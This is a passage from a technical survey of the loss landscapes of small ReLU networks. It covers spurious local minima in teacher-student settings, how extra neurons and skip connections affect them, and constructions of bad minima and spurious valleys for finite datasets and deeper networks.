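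They take this as evidence against the popular idea that training works because it favours flat minima and flat minima are the good ones. In this problem, a good minimum and a bad one can be almost equally flat in every direction. The result only rules out measures of flatness based on the Hessian's eigenvalues alone, not measures of how far the low region around a minimum extends.

The agreement is also loose at practical sizes. At k = 20, 1/√k is 0.22, which is larger than the smallest eigenvalue. In Safran and Shamir's runs at that size, the smallest eigenvalue averaged 0.038 at the spurious minima, compared with 0.091 at a global minimum.

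Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a difference in the next terms of the series. He traced the gentlest way up from a minimum by following the lowest-loss point on small spheres of increasing radius around it. That path starts in a direction of least curvature. These directions form a space of (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 dimensions when all neurons are reversed, but a space of only k − 2 dimensions, with a different symmetry, when one neuron is reversed. The least curvature is also lower at the high-loss minima. At k = 100, the two leading terms give 0.059 with all neurons reversed and 0.081 with one. These differences distinguish the two kinds of minima, but they don't yet explain why training avoids one of them, since the shape of the loss near a minimum reveals little about which starting points lead there.

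### How many neurons end up reversed

Huang and colleagues studied the same minima by following the course of training. For a given teacher, two matrices determine all the lengths and angles in the loss formula. Q holds the products wᵢ·wⱼ between student vectors, and R holds the products wᵢ·vⱼ between student and teacher vectors. (They divide both by d to match their scaling of the weights.) At n = k = 17, the matrices contain 442 separate numbers, whatever the input dimension, whereas a network with 784 inputs would have 13,328 weights.

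The gradient depends on the same products, so under gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps), Q and R follow differential equations that don't involve individual weights. Q and R stop changing at a minimum, so every minimum is a fixed point of these equations. It must also be stable, meaning that nearby trajectories return to it.

To solve for the fixed points, Huang and colleagues assumed that all reversed neurons are alike and all aligned neurons are alike. This leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns for each number of reversed neurons. The assumption is equivalent to Arjevani and Field's symmetry, and simulations supported it. From 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered tightly around separate levels that matched those computed from the equations. When the teacher vectors were random rather than exactly perpendicular, in 196 to 784 dimensions, the losses spread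 out more around each level but stayed centred on the same values.

The table shows how the runs at n = k = 17 ended. Its last column, which follows from the symmetry of each family, gives the number of ways to choose which neurons are reversed.

| Reversed neurons | Share of runs | Minima of this kind per global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 1 |
| 1 | 27.52% | 17 |
| 2 | 29.05% | 136 |
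| 3 | 18.94% | 680 |
| 4 | 7.55% | 2,380 |

So a typical failure at this size has about two reversed neurons. Their number also determines the loss, which is roughly 0.017 per reversed neuron by Arjevani and Field's leading term. This gives an average loss of 0.036 over the failed runs in the table. Safran and Shamir measured an average of 0.027, so the leading term is still about a third too high at k = 17.

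Dividing the shares by the last column shows how attractive a single minimum is. A given minimum with one reversed neuron attracts about an eighth as many runs as a given global minimum, and each further reversed neuron reduces this by roughly another factor of eight. Spurious minima attract many runs because there are so many of them. At k = 6 there are only six per global minimum, and each attracted about one run for every 2,000 that a global minimum did, although that estimate rests on three failed runs. Larger networks fail more often because they have more spurious minima per global minimum and because each one attracts a larger share of the starting points.

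Nobody has derived these shares from the landscape. Huang and colleagues leave the size of the regions that lead to each minimum as an open problem. Minima with many reversed neurons are rare, they suggest, because the more neurons are reversed, the more the others have to compensate, until the arrangement becomes unstable. This explanation can't hold for every number of reversed neurons, because the minima with all neurons reversed are stable, but it may well describe the part of the landscape that training visits. Giving the student spare neurons can also turn some of these minima into saddles.

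### Why the noise in SGD doesn't help

The same equations show why one-pass SGD, which uses each example only once, gets stuck in the same places. A fresh example gives a gradient that is correct on average, so the average step is a step of gradient descent on the population loss. The noise enters through Q. When two student vectors each take a step proportional to the step size η, their inner product changes by two terms proportional to η and one proportional to η². The first two are those of gradient descent, while the third contains the inner product of the two noisy gradients and doesn't average out.

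In the scaling that Huang and colleagues use, the ordinary terms change the overlaps by about η/d per step, so training takes on the order of d/η steps. The extra term is about η²/d per step, so its total over the whole run is of order η, which vanishes as η goes to zero. R has no such term because the teacher's vectors don't move. The remaining random fluctuations cancel out when the input dimension is large. With small η and large input dimension, SGD therefore follows the path of gradient flow and stops at the same fixed points.

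With a larger step size, the extra term remains and could shift the fixed points or make some of them unstable. The argument also doesn't apply to training that reuses examples from a finite dataset.

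## Do extra neurons or skip connections remove the spurious minima?

When the teacher vectors are perpendicular, extra student neurons remove many of the spurious minima and make training less likely to end at the rest. For some other teachers, no number of extra neurons removes them all. A linear skip connection, which adds a trained linear function of the input to the network's output, removes all spurious minima if the teacher's vectors lie in a plane and no output weight is negative.

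### One extra neuron, then two

Livni and colleagues had already noticed in 2014 that extra neurons seem to help. Safran and Shamir measured the effect by repeating their matched-width experiment with wider students, up to n = 20, again from 1,000 random starts for each size. These are some of the shares of runs that ended in a verified spurious minimum:

| Teacher neurons (k) | Failures at n = k | Failures at n = k + 1 |
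|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, they found no spurious minima at any size they tried. The minima that remained with one extra neuron were also closer to being saddles. At k = 19, their smallest Hessian eigenvalue averaged 0.0077, compared with 0.038 at matched width.

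A single extra neuron helps less as the teacher grows. At matched width, the failure rate passes 50% between k = 11 and k = 12. With one extra neuron, it reaches 50% at about k = 19, so the extra neuron seems to postpone the problem until k is seven or eight larger. Two extra neurons might only postpone it further, since the tests with two stopped at k = 18, and Safran and Shamir warn that spurious minima may exist at larger sizes.

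Theories of very wide networks don't explain why one extra neuron makes such a difference, because they require far more. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss near a minimum.

### Splitting a neuron

Suppose a student is at a spurious minimum, and we replace one of its neurons, w, with two neurons, αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. The outputs of the two new neurons add up to the original neuron's output, so the wider network computes the same function and has the same loss.

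The new point is also critical. The gradient for a neuron is the average of the student's error times the input x, taken over the inputs on which that neuron is active. The split doesn't change the error, and both pieces are active on exactly the same inputs as w. Each piece therefore has the same gradient as w had, which is zero.

Unlike the original network, however, the wider one can tilt the two pieces apart, to αw + u and (1 − α)w − u, where u is a small vector perpendicular to w. Their sum is still w, so the output stays the same on inputs where both pieces are active or both are inactive. On the remaining inputs, which are nearly perpendicular to w, exactly one piece is active and the total output rises. Tilting therefore lowers the loss if the student's output was too low on those inputs.

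The Hessian makes this precise. When a single neuron w moves by u, the loss changes at second order through two effects:

- The neuron's output changes on the half of the inputs where it is active. This always contributes a curvature of ½.
- The neuron's boundary, the set of inputs perpendicular to w, rotates. This contributes a matrix H′, which depends on the student's error at the boundary.

The neuron's own block of the Hessian is therefore ½I + H′, where I is the identity matrix. When two pieces tilt apart, the first effect cancels because their sum stays the same. What remains is a second derivative of

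uᵀH′u / (α(1 − α))

If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, we can take u along its eigenvector, and the loss falls. The spurious minimum has become a saddle.

In the certified six-neuron minimum described earlier, the published weights give the reversed neuron's H′ one eigenvalue of about −0.090, four of about −0.050, and one of zero along w. In the original network, the ½ outweighs all of these. After the neuron is split, it no longer does, so tilting the two pieces apart in any of five independent directions lowers the loss.

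Safran and colleagues proved that if the teacher vectors are orthonormal, n is at most k, and the lengths of the student's vectors add up to at most k, then every spurious minimum has a neuron that gives a saddle when split, whatever the value of α. Adding a neuron with zero weights, which corresponds to α = 0 or 1, also removes the minimum.

With Gaussian inputs, a neuron's average output is its length divided by √(2π), so the condition on the lengths means that the student's average output is no higher than the teacher's. In the six-neuron minimum, the lengths add up to 5.98, just under the limit of 6. For an arbitrary local minimum, Safran and colleagues could prove only that the sum is at most kn.

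They therefore checked the condition numerically at matched width. For every k from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary random starts and from 100 starts with very long vectors, whose lengths added up to about 2k². Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, usually with a sum slightly below k. At each minimum, H′ had a negative eigenvalue for every neuron, so it wouldn't matter which neuron was split. These computations used ordinary arithmetic, so they don't rigorously certify the results.

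Huang and colleagues tested the same idea by tracking training. They took spurious minima at matched width, added an inactive neuron, and moved the weights by a small random amount. Gradient descent had returned the network to the minimum without the extra neuron, but the enlarged network moved away.

### Perfect solutions become less regular

Extra neurons can remove the loss's useful convexity around perfect solutions. At matched width, the perfect solutions are isolated points, and the loss is convex near each of them because it curves upward in every direction. But Safran and colleagues proved that when n is greater than k, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a perfect solution whose neurons are all nonzero.

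An example with two perpendicular teacher vectors, v₁ and v₂, and three student neurons shows why. Suppose the student's vectors are ½v₁, ½v₁ and v₂, which is a perfect solution. Tilting the first two apart, by adding tv₂ to one and −tv₂ to the other, doesn't change the loss at second order because the student makes no errors. If the third vector is slightly shorter, (1 − δ)v₂, the student's output is a little too low, including at the boundary of the first two neurons. The second derivative of the loss with respect to t is then −4δ/π at t = 0. This is negative for any positive δ, so points with downward curvature exist arbitrarily close to the perfect solution.

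The same tilt can slow down the end of training. If the third vector is exactly v₂, tilting the first two by t causes an error of order t on a fraction of the inputs that is also of order t. The loss is therefore of order t³, while the squared gradient is of order t⁴. Standard proofs of fast convergence require the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which says that the squared gradient is at least some fixed multiple of the loss. Safran and colleagues proved that this condition fails near every such perfect solution when the network has extra neurons.

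When several student neurons share a teacher vector, the loss surface generally curves upward away from a perfect solution. The exceptions are the few directions in which the neurons' movements cancel out, as they do in the tilt. Safran and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with small random perturbations converges when it starts close enough to a perfect solution, but the proof depends on a conjecture about the curvature that they could only test numerically.

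Extra neurons help because their freedom to tilt creates downhill directions out of bad minima. The same freedom makes the good minima flat, so the perfect solutions don't become more sharply defined.

### Minima that survive

The splitting theorem only covers critical points that come from a narrower student. A wider student can also have spurious minima of its own, and Safran and Shamir had already certified some. The smallest has k = 8 and n = 9. Seven of its neurons nearly match teacher vectors, and the other two are

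w₈ = (0.1263, 0.1263, 0.1263, 0.1263, 0.1263, 0.1263, 0.1263, −0.1890)

w₉ = (0.0687, 0.0687, 0.0687, 0.0687, 0.0687, 0.0687, 0.0687, −0.4862)

Both neurons point away from the remaining teacher vector v₈, at about 120 and 160 degrees from it. They are 40 degrees apart, so they are not pieces of a split neuron, which would point in the same direction. The arrangement looks as if a reversed neuron had split and its pieces had tilted apart until they reached another minimum. The loss at this minimum is 0.021, about the same as at the matched-width minima for k = 8.

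Arjevani and Field (2022) explained which symmetric families survive. They again wrote the critical points and their Hessian eigenvalues as series in k, now for networks with extra neurons. To prove that a critical point is a saddle, they could look for a negative eigenvalue in a smaller block of the Hessian because, by Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the full matrix then has one too.

The family in which every neuron is reversed disappears with one extra neuron. A group of k − 1 eigenvalues becomes negative and approaches

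¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075

as k grows. The other eigenvalues stay positive, so this is a narrow escape. It also has little practical effect, because gradient descent from ordinary starts was never seen to reach this family in the first place.

The family with one reversed neuron matters more for training and is harder to remove. At matched width, its minima exist for k ≥ 6. With one extra neuron, they still exist for k ≥ 8, which agrees with the smallest case Safran and Shamir found. With two extra neurons, the whole family turns into saddles. Arjevani and Field found that less symmetric minima generally require more extra neurons to remove.

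Huang and colleagues measured how often training reaches the survivors. They integrated their equations for the overlaps between neurons from 10,000 random starts, with k = 17 and zero, one or two extra neurons:

| Reversed neurons | n = 17 | n = 18 | n = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
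| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The last column conflicts with another table in the same paper, which gives a success rate of only 77.50% for gradient descent at n = 19, also from 10,000 starts. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure fits better with Safran and Shamir's results, which include no spurious minima in 1,000 runs at this size. It is also close to the 99.48% that Huang and colleagues report when they also train the output weights. The lower figure may include runs that had not finished, since training can be slow near flat sets of solutions, but this is a guess.

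The results at n = 18 vary less. The paper's success rates range from 57.50% to 64.18%, and in the count with the lowest rate, 5.62% of runs reached no minimum. Safran and Shamir's runs did better at this size, with about 21% ending in verified spurious minima. In all of these counts, one extra neuron helps a great deal, but many runs still fail.

According to Huang and colleagues, minima with one reversed neuron become unstable when the student has one extra neuron, while some with two or more reversed neurons persist. This seems to conflict with Arjevani and Field, whose family of minima with one unmatched teacher vector survives one extra neuron when k is at least 8. The two groups may be counting differently, since the nine-neuron minimum above has only one unmatched teacher vector but two student neurons that point away from it. Such minima are also easy to miss. Safran and Shamir found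 them in at most three runs per thousand for k up to 12.

### A teacher for which no width is enough

These results all concern perpendicular teacher vectors, and other teachers can be worse. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* shows that its planar three-neuron teacher, described earlier, has a spurious minimum at every student width of three or more, with all output weights positive.

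The construction uses neuron splitting in the opposite way. In the plane, the inputs on a neuron's boundary form a single line, and two pieces of a neuron can tilt apart only along that line. H′ therefore reduces to one number, whose sign depends on whether the student's output along the line is too high or too low. At the three-neuron minimum, the output is too high along one neuron's line. Tilting apart the pieces of that neuron would raise the output further and increase the loss, so the pieces stay together.

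We can split the same neuron into any number of pieces, so a student network of any larger width also has a spurious minimum, where it computes the same function as the narrower one. This minimum is flat, because the pieces can share the output weight in different proportions without changing the loss, but no nearby point has a lower loss.

This doesn't contradict the splitting theorem. The theorem assumes that the teacher vectors are perpendicular to each other, which three vectors in a plane cannot be. It also guarantees only that splitting at least one of the neurons gives a saddle, and the construction splits a neuron that doesn't give one. Safran and colleagues found no such neurons for perpendicular teachers.

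Extra width is also of limited use in the plane because, at any critical point where all the student's output weights are positive, its neurons have at most 2k distinct directions, where k is the number of teacher neurons, no matter how wide the student is. With the three-neuron teacher, the thousand neurons would share at most six directions. The result doesn't show how often gradient descent ends in such a minimum, and wide students might still avoid it from most starting points.

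### What a linear skip changes

With a linear skip, the student's output is

f(x) = b·x + a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙ·x)

where training adjusts the vector b along with the other weights. This adds only d parameters, but it removes the reason for neurons to get stuck in the reversed position. If a neuron's vector is −v₁ instead of v₁, the skip can correct it completely by taking b = v₁, because max(0, −z) + z = max(0, z). The other neurons don't have to lean toward v₁ to compensate.

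The main theorem of *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* applies to teachers whose output weights are positive and whose neurons' weight vectors lie in a common plane, whatever the input dimension. The teacher may also have a linear skip. If the student has a trained skip and at least as many neurons as the teacher, every local minimum with nonnegative student output weights has zero loss. Under this sign condition, adding a trained skip to a three-neuron student therefore removes the spurious minima for the three-neuron teacher, which no number of extra neurons can remove.

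The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. For any setting of the neurons, the best b cancels the linear part of the error. What remains is the loss of a network whose neurons compute |z|/2, the even part of the ReLU. A vector and its reverse are then equivalent, so each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin.
2. If a neuron has an output weight of zero at a local minimum, the loss must already be zero. Otherwise, a small change to that neuron's direction and output weight would lower the loss. All the other neurons lie in the teacher's plane, by the result on spans described earlier, so an angle is enough to describe each line.
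3. Let F(θ) be proportional to the slope of the loss as a neuron at angle θ gains output weight. At a local minimum, both F and its derivative are zero at every student line.
4. Between these lines, F satisfies the equation for the shape of a thin elastic ring under point forces, with student and teacher lines pushing in opposite directions. Solving it shows that, at a spurious minimum, every gap between neighbouring student lines contains a teacher line. It also shows that F curves downward at every student line.
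5. There are therefore at most k distinct student lines. If n is greater than k, two neurons must share a line. Because F curves downward there, tilting these neurons apart lowers the loss, so the point is not a minimum.
6. If n = k, the student and teacher lines must alternate exactly. For this case, the proof constructs a different change to the weights that lowers the loss.

Step 5 uses neuron splitting again. The curvature of F at a student line has the same sign as H′ would have for that neuron. Without a skip connection, the sign can be positive, which is why the three-neuron teacher has spurious minima at every width. With a skip connection, the sign is negative at every student line of a candidate spurious minimum, so no two neurons can stay together there.

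Zhou, Ge and Jin had proved in 2021 that gradient descent converges to a perfect solution for this kind of network, assuming that the teacher's directions are well separated and the loss is already small at the start. The new theorem needs neither assumption, but it describes only the loss surface and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges.

A version of this result also holds for finite datasets. For any given radius, if the teacher labels enough inputs and their distribution is close enough to Gaussian, then any student weights with the lowest loss within that radius of them fit the data exactly. Local minima that are lowest only within a smaller radius might still exist, and the smaller the chosen radius, the closer to Gaussian the data may have to be.

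### Teachers outside the plane

The theorem doesn't cover the teachers that started this line of work, because six perpendicular vectors don't fit in a plane. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* conjectures that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, and that for any teacher with positive output weights and any student with a trained skip and at least as many neurons as the teacher, every local minimum with nonnegative student output weights has zero loss. Step 2 of the proof works in higher dimensions, apart from the reduction to angles. Step 4 doesn't, because it relies on the order of lines around a circle, and lines in three or more dimensions have no such order. Nobody has found a substitute for this argument.

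Even a proof of the conjecture would not cover networks with biases, output weights of mixed sign, or more than one hidden layer. Skip connections in practical deep networks usually bypass a few layers at a time, and the theorem doesn't show how these connections affect the loss surface.

One observation weakly supports the conjecture. At the certified six-neuron minimum, the gradients of the linear and even parts of the loss are equal and opposite, and neither is zero. A trained skip removes the linear part, so the point is no longer critical. Gradient descent would move away from it but might still converge to another spurious minimum nearby, and a proof would have to rule this out.

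## Do spurious minima exist for finite datasets and deeper networks?

Spurious minima exist for finite datasets at any width and depth, and they are easier to construct than in the Gaussian problem. Gaussian inputs extend without limit in every direction, so each neuron's boundary, where its ReLU switches on, has inputs on both sides. A finite dataset covers only a limited region, so the boundary of a neuron with a bias can lie outside it. The neuron then acts on the data either as a linear function or as zero. When every neuron does this, the network can't fit the data better than a linear model, and small changes to the weights don't improve the fit.

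### A trap with three data points

Suppose the inputs are x = −1, 0 and 1 and the targets are 0, 1 and 0. (A dataset in Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, reduces to this one after a change of coordinates.) The network has two hidden neurons with biases b₁ and b₂, and an output bias c:

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ max(0, w₂x + b₂) + c

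A perfect solution is f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is a tent with its peak at zero. Now consider

f(x) = max(0, x + 2) + max(0, 2 − x) − 11/3

Both neurons are active on all three inputs, so the network's output there is (x + 2) + (2 − x) − 11/3, or ⅓. The loss is 1/9. After any small change to the weights, both neurons are still active on all three inputs, because the smallest value inside either ReLU was 1. The output on the data is therefore still some linear function αx + β, with a loss of

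(2α² + 3β² − 2β + 1)/6

This is lowest at α = 0 and β = ⅓, where the network already is. No nearby setting gives a lower value, so the point is a spurious local minimum.

Dead neurons create a similar trap. The network max(0, x − 2) + max(0, −x − 2) + ⅓ also outputs ⅓ on all the data, and small parameter changes can alter these outputs only through the output bias. The two traps have the same loss here because the best linear fit is constant. If the third target were 1 instead of 0, the all-active network would be stuck at a loss of 1/36 and the all-dead one at 1/9, although 1 − max(0, −x) would fit the data perfectly.

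Extra neurons don't remove these minima. A thousand neurons that are all active on the data still add up to a linear function.

### From three points to almost any dataset

Yun and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a spurious local minimum for practically every real dataset. The first half of their proof uses the construction above, which takes the best linear fit and chooses biases that keep every neuron active. The second half shows that the network can reach a lower loss, even if it can't fit the data perfectly. They order the examples by their linear predictions and look for a cut where the errors on one side don't sum to zero. Two neurons with boundaries near the cut can then shift the predictions on either side in opposite directions, which lowers the loss. With targets 0, 1 and 1, for example, lowering the first prediction by 1/9 and raising the other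 two by 1/9 reduces the loss from 0.028 to 0.022. A separate argument covers datasets that have no such cut.

In *Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks*, He, Wang and Tao (2020) extended this to deep networks, multiple outputs and other losses, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. They chose biases that keep the data on a single linear piece of the activation function in every layer.

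Networks with smooth activation functions can also have spurious local minima, even though these functions have no exactly linear pieces. One example uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that curves upward for negative inputs, on the three-point dataset with targets 0, 1 and 0. If every neuron receives negative inputs and has a positive output weight, the network's output also curves upward in x, and it still does after any small enough change to the weights. The targets curve downward, so the best-fitting upward-curving function is the constant ⅓. A network that outputs ⅓ in this way is therefore at a local minimum, however many neurons it has.

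Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, use the same principle for deep networks. They find weights from which every small change moves the outputs into a half-space where no point has lower loss. They had first tried to prove that sub-optimal local minima don't exist, and succeeded for one and then two training examples under mild conditions on the activation function. The proof failed for three examples, and that failure led them to a counterexample.

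The main theorems have these conditions:

| Theorem | Network | Activation function | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | One hidden layer of at least two neurons, one output | ReLU or leaky ReLU | Distinct inputs, no perfect linear fit |
| He and colleagues | Any depth, every hidden layer wider than the output | Nearly any piecewise linear function | Distinct inputs, no perfect linear fit |
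| Ding and colleagues, general | Any depth, at least two neurons in the last hidden layer | Nearly any function that is curved somewhere | Almost any inputs, more than d²/2 + 3d/2 of them, with specially chosen targets |
| Ding and colleagues, sigmoid | One hidden layer, at least as many neurons as examples | Sigmoid | Almost any set of more than five one-dimensional inputs, with targets from a set of positive volume |

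The results for piecewise linear functions are more practical, since hardly any real dataset has a perfect linear fit. The general theorem for smooth functions is more limited. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values each, so the theorem would need about 4.7 million images, but the training set has 50,000. The theorem also guarantees a spurious minimum only for some targets, which may not resemble real labels.

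*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) points out that its theorems on the existence of spurious minima apply to the error on new data as well as to the training loss, because the proofs don't depend on what the loss is used for.

### Would training ever get there?

A network whose neurons are all active on every data point is linear on the data, but random starting weights rarely produce such a network. In the three-point example, if each neuron's weight and bias are independent standard normal variables, a neuron's boundary lies outside the data with probability ½. All n boundaries lie outside with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a million for 20 neurons.

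Liu (2021), in *Spurious Local Minima Are Common for Deep Neural Networks*, makes this objection to the earlier constructions and offers a richer one. Liu's example is a set of 40 evenly spaced points on the curve y = x² between −1 and 1. Divide them into a left and a right half and fit each half with its own best line. The lines meet at zero, between the two middle points, and a ReLU network can produce both:

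f(x) ≈ max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1/6

Small changes to the weights move the lines slightly, but each point is still fitted by the same line. Since each line was the best fit for its own points, the loss can't fall. Splitting the points into three or four groups gives more minima in the same way, and each is spurious if a finer grouping fits better.

These minima are more natural than those of an all-active network, and many also have lower loss. For many evenly spaced points split into equal groups, the loss is about 0.044 with one line, 0.0028 with two and 0.0005 with three.

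Liu proved that deep fully connected and convolutional networks have spurious local minima for any dataset that a linear model cannot fit perfectly. In the general construction, however, large biases keep every neuron in the first layer active, and only later layers switch between the linear pieces. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this arrangement. The proof shows that many spurious minima exist, but it does not establish how likely training is to end in one.

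### What happens within one activation pattern

Positive results start from the same observation as the constructions of spurious minima. The weights that make the same neurons active on the same examples form a cell of the loss landscape, and within a cell a ReLU network behaves much like a linear one.

Kawaguchi proved that linear networks of any depth and any layer widths have no spurious minima. The proof assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, where X contains the inputs and Y the targets, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the eigenvalues of a third matrix computed from the data are distinct. Sun and colleagues give a simpler explanation. The output of a linear network depends only on the product of its weight matrices, so training amounts to searching for a single matrix. That search, which is linear regression when there is one output, has no spurious minima, and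 splitting the matrix into layers doesn't create any.

The same property of linear networks explains the all-active trap. Within its cell, the network reaches the best linear fit, which is the lowest loss possible there. He and colleagues proved more generally that, for networks with one hidden layer, every local minimum inside a cell has the lowest loss in that cell. This is because the output depends on the weights only through the products aᵢwᵢ while the activation pattern is fixed, and the loss is convex in these products. The important question is therefore how many cells have a high minimum loss.

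Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, answered this for leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let e₁, …, e_N be the network's errors on N examples. At a local minimum inside a cell, each neuron i must satisfy

Σⱼ eⱼ sᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

where sᵢⱼ is the slope of neuron i's activation function on example j. Each neuron contributes d equations, one per input coordinate, so there are nd equations for N unknown errors. If N of them are independent, every error must be zero and the minimum is global. A spurious minimum therefore needs a pattern that makes many equations redundant. The all-active network is the extreme case, because all n neurons then contribute the same d equations.

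Soudry and Hoffer proved that random weights very rarely give such a redundant pattern. They measured a cell's size by the probability that random Gaussian hidden weights fall into it. As N grows, the cells with minima that misclassify at least a fixed fraction of the examples become exponentially small compared with the cells that contain global minima. The result holds for arbitrary labels, but it requires that the inputs are Gaussian, that d grows faster than √N, and that the number of neurons exceeds roughly N log⁴N/d.

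When N is very large, this is much less width than one neuron per example. At practical sizes the logarithms matter, and the formula, taken literally, requires over 200,000 neurons for CIFAR-10. The theorem also doesn't cover minima on the borders between cells. And many training runs could still end in a small cell, since training usually leaves the cell where it started.

The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. In 2017, Soudry and Hoffer trained a network with only 16 hidden neurons to separate CIFAR images into two classes, and it misclassified fewer than 0.1% of the training images. The network had about as many weights as there were training images.

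### No spurious valleys

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) proved in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many neurons as training examples. This means that from any starting point, there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. The result holds for any continuous activation function and any convex loss on the outputs, and none of the counterexamples above contradict it.

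The proof constructs the path:

1. For each neuron, list its outputs on the N examples. If the lists don't already span every pattern of outputs that such neurons can produce on the data, at least one neuron's list is a combination of the others.
2. Gradually transfer that neuron's output weight to the others, in the proportions that keep the network's outputs the same. The neuron now contributes nothing.
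3. Change its incoming weights until its list is no longer a combination of the others. The loss stays the same because the neuron's output weight is zero.
4. Repeat until the lists span everything they can. Then move the output weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises on the way.

The all-active trap from the start of this section has such an exit. Its two neurons and its output bias act as three adjustable units for three examples. The path first lowers both output weights from 1 to 0 while raising the output bias from −11/3 to ⅓, which keeps the output on the data at ⅓. It then lowers both hidden biases from 2 to 0, which has no effect while the output weights are zero. Finally, it moves the output weights to −1 and the output bias to 1 together, which turns the network into the tent and steadily reduces the loss from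 1/9 to zero.

Gradient descent doesn't take this route, because the gradient stays zero until the hidden biases drop below 1. A landscape without spurious valleys can therefore contain flat traps like this one, but not strict spurious minima, where every nearby point has higher loss.

The two properties are easy to confuse. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces its theorem on valleys as a proof that wide shallow networks have no spurious local minima, which is true only of strict minima. A similar confusion lasted more than two decades. In 1995, Yu and Chen claimed that every local minimum of a sigmoid network is global if the network has at least as many neurons as examples. According to Sun and colleagues, Yu and Chen's proof showed that a tiny push from any point can reach a strictly downhill path to a global minimum. But the starting point can still be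 a spurious local minimum. If it lies on the floor of a flat-bottomed valley, the push can move the network slightly up the side, and from there a path can slope gently down along the side until the valley opens out. Ding and colleagues' counterexamples then showed that the claim itself was false.

One neuron per example is a lot, but the condition can't just be dropped. Venturi and colleagues proved that for any fixed width, some data distribution in two or more dimensions gives a ReLU network a spurious valley. The lowest loss in this valley can exceed the global minimum by any amount, although that partly reflects the scale of the targets, since multiplying all targets by 10 multiplies the squared loss by 100.

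These distributions are worst cases. For more ordinary targets, Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with random hidden weights very probably has a path along which the loss never rises and ends within roughly 1/n of its lowest possible value. The path changes only the output weights. A randomly initialized wide network is therefore unlikely to start in a high valley, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent, which changes all the weights at once, follows such a path.

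### Neurons that leave the data

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the simple traps are more relevant than Liu's objection implies. It is rare for every neuron's boundary to lie outside the data, but training often pushes some boundaries there.

Sandbrink and colleagues trained students on 10,000 Gaussian inputs labelled by small teachers. Unlike in Safran and Shamir's problem, the students had biases and also trained their output weights. The teachers came in three kinds:

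- Dissimilar teachers have weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible, and half of their output weights are negative.
- Standard teachers have random weight vectors, random output weights and no biases.
- Similar teachers have weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all their output weights are positive.

These are the shares of ReLU students that reached a global minimum at matched width, with two-dimensional inputs:

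| Neurons (n = k) | Dissimilar teachers | Standard teachers | Similar teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

So even two-neuron students often fail, whereas every run with fewer than six neurons succeeded in the Gaussian population problem. Success rates are higher with more input dimensions. With four neurons and eight-dimensional inputs, they are 82%, 79% and 63% for the three kinds of teacher. The teachers ranked in mostly the same order with two smooth activation functions, softplus and tanh.

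Many of the failures involve neurons whose boundaries have moved past the last data point. Sandbrink and colleagues show how this happens with a single student neuron and a single teacher neuron. With unlimited data and an output weight that always takes its best value, the student always converges to the teacher. But if the student starts out pointing in a very different direction from the teacher, its boundary first moves far from the origin and then returns. With 10,000 examples, the most extreme input in a given direction is usually a little under four standard deviations out, and a boundary that moves past it may never return.

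If all the data are on the inactive side of the neuron's boundary, the neuron is dead and gets no gradient. If they are all on the active side, the neuron is linear on the data and still gets a gradient. Whether its boundary then moves back toward the data depends on the sign of its output weight and on the remaining errors. With the wrong sign, the neuron can be stuck at a true local minimum.

Training on finite data can fail even where the population loss has no spurious minima. The idealized two-neuron model described earlier has none when the teacher's output weights have the same sign. But many students of such teachers got stuck when trained with ordinary gradient descent on a finite dataset. These students also had biases and learned their output weights gradually, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset's size.

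In larger networks, when the teacher's output weights all had the same sign, most failures involved neurons whose boundaries lay outside the data. Failures with every boundary among the data were more common when the teacher's output weights had mixed signs. These failures more closely resemble the reversed neurons in the Gaussian problem.

A neuron with the wrong output sign needs time to correct it before its boundary drifts out of the data. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore made the output weights learn faster and the hidden biases more slowly. Fewer neurons drifted out, so more students reached a global minimum. Making the hidden biases learn faster had the opposite effect. Switching from gradient descent to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, did not improve the success rate.

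## Are independently trained networks joined by low-loss paths?

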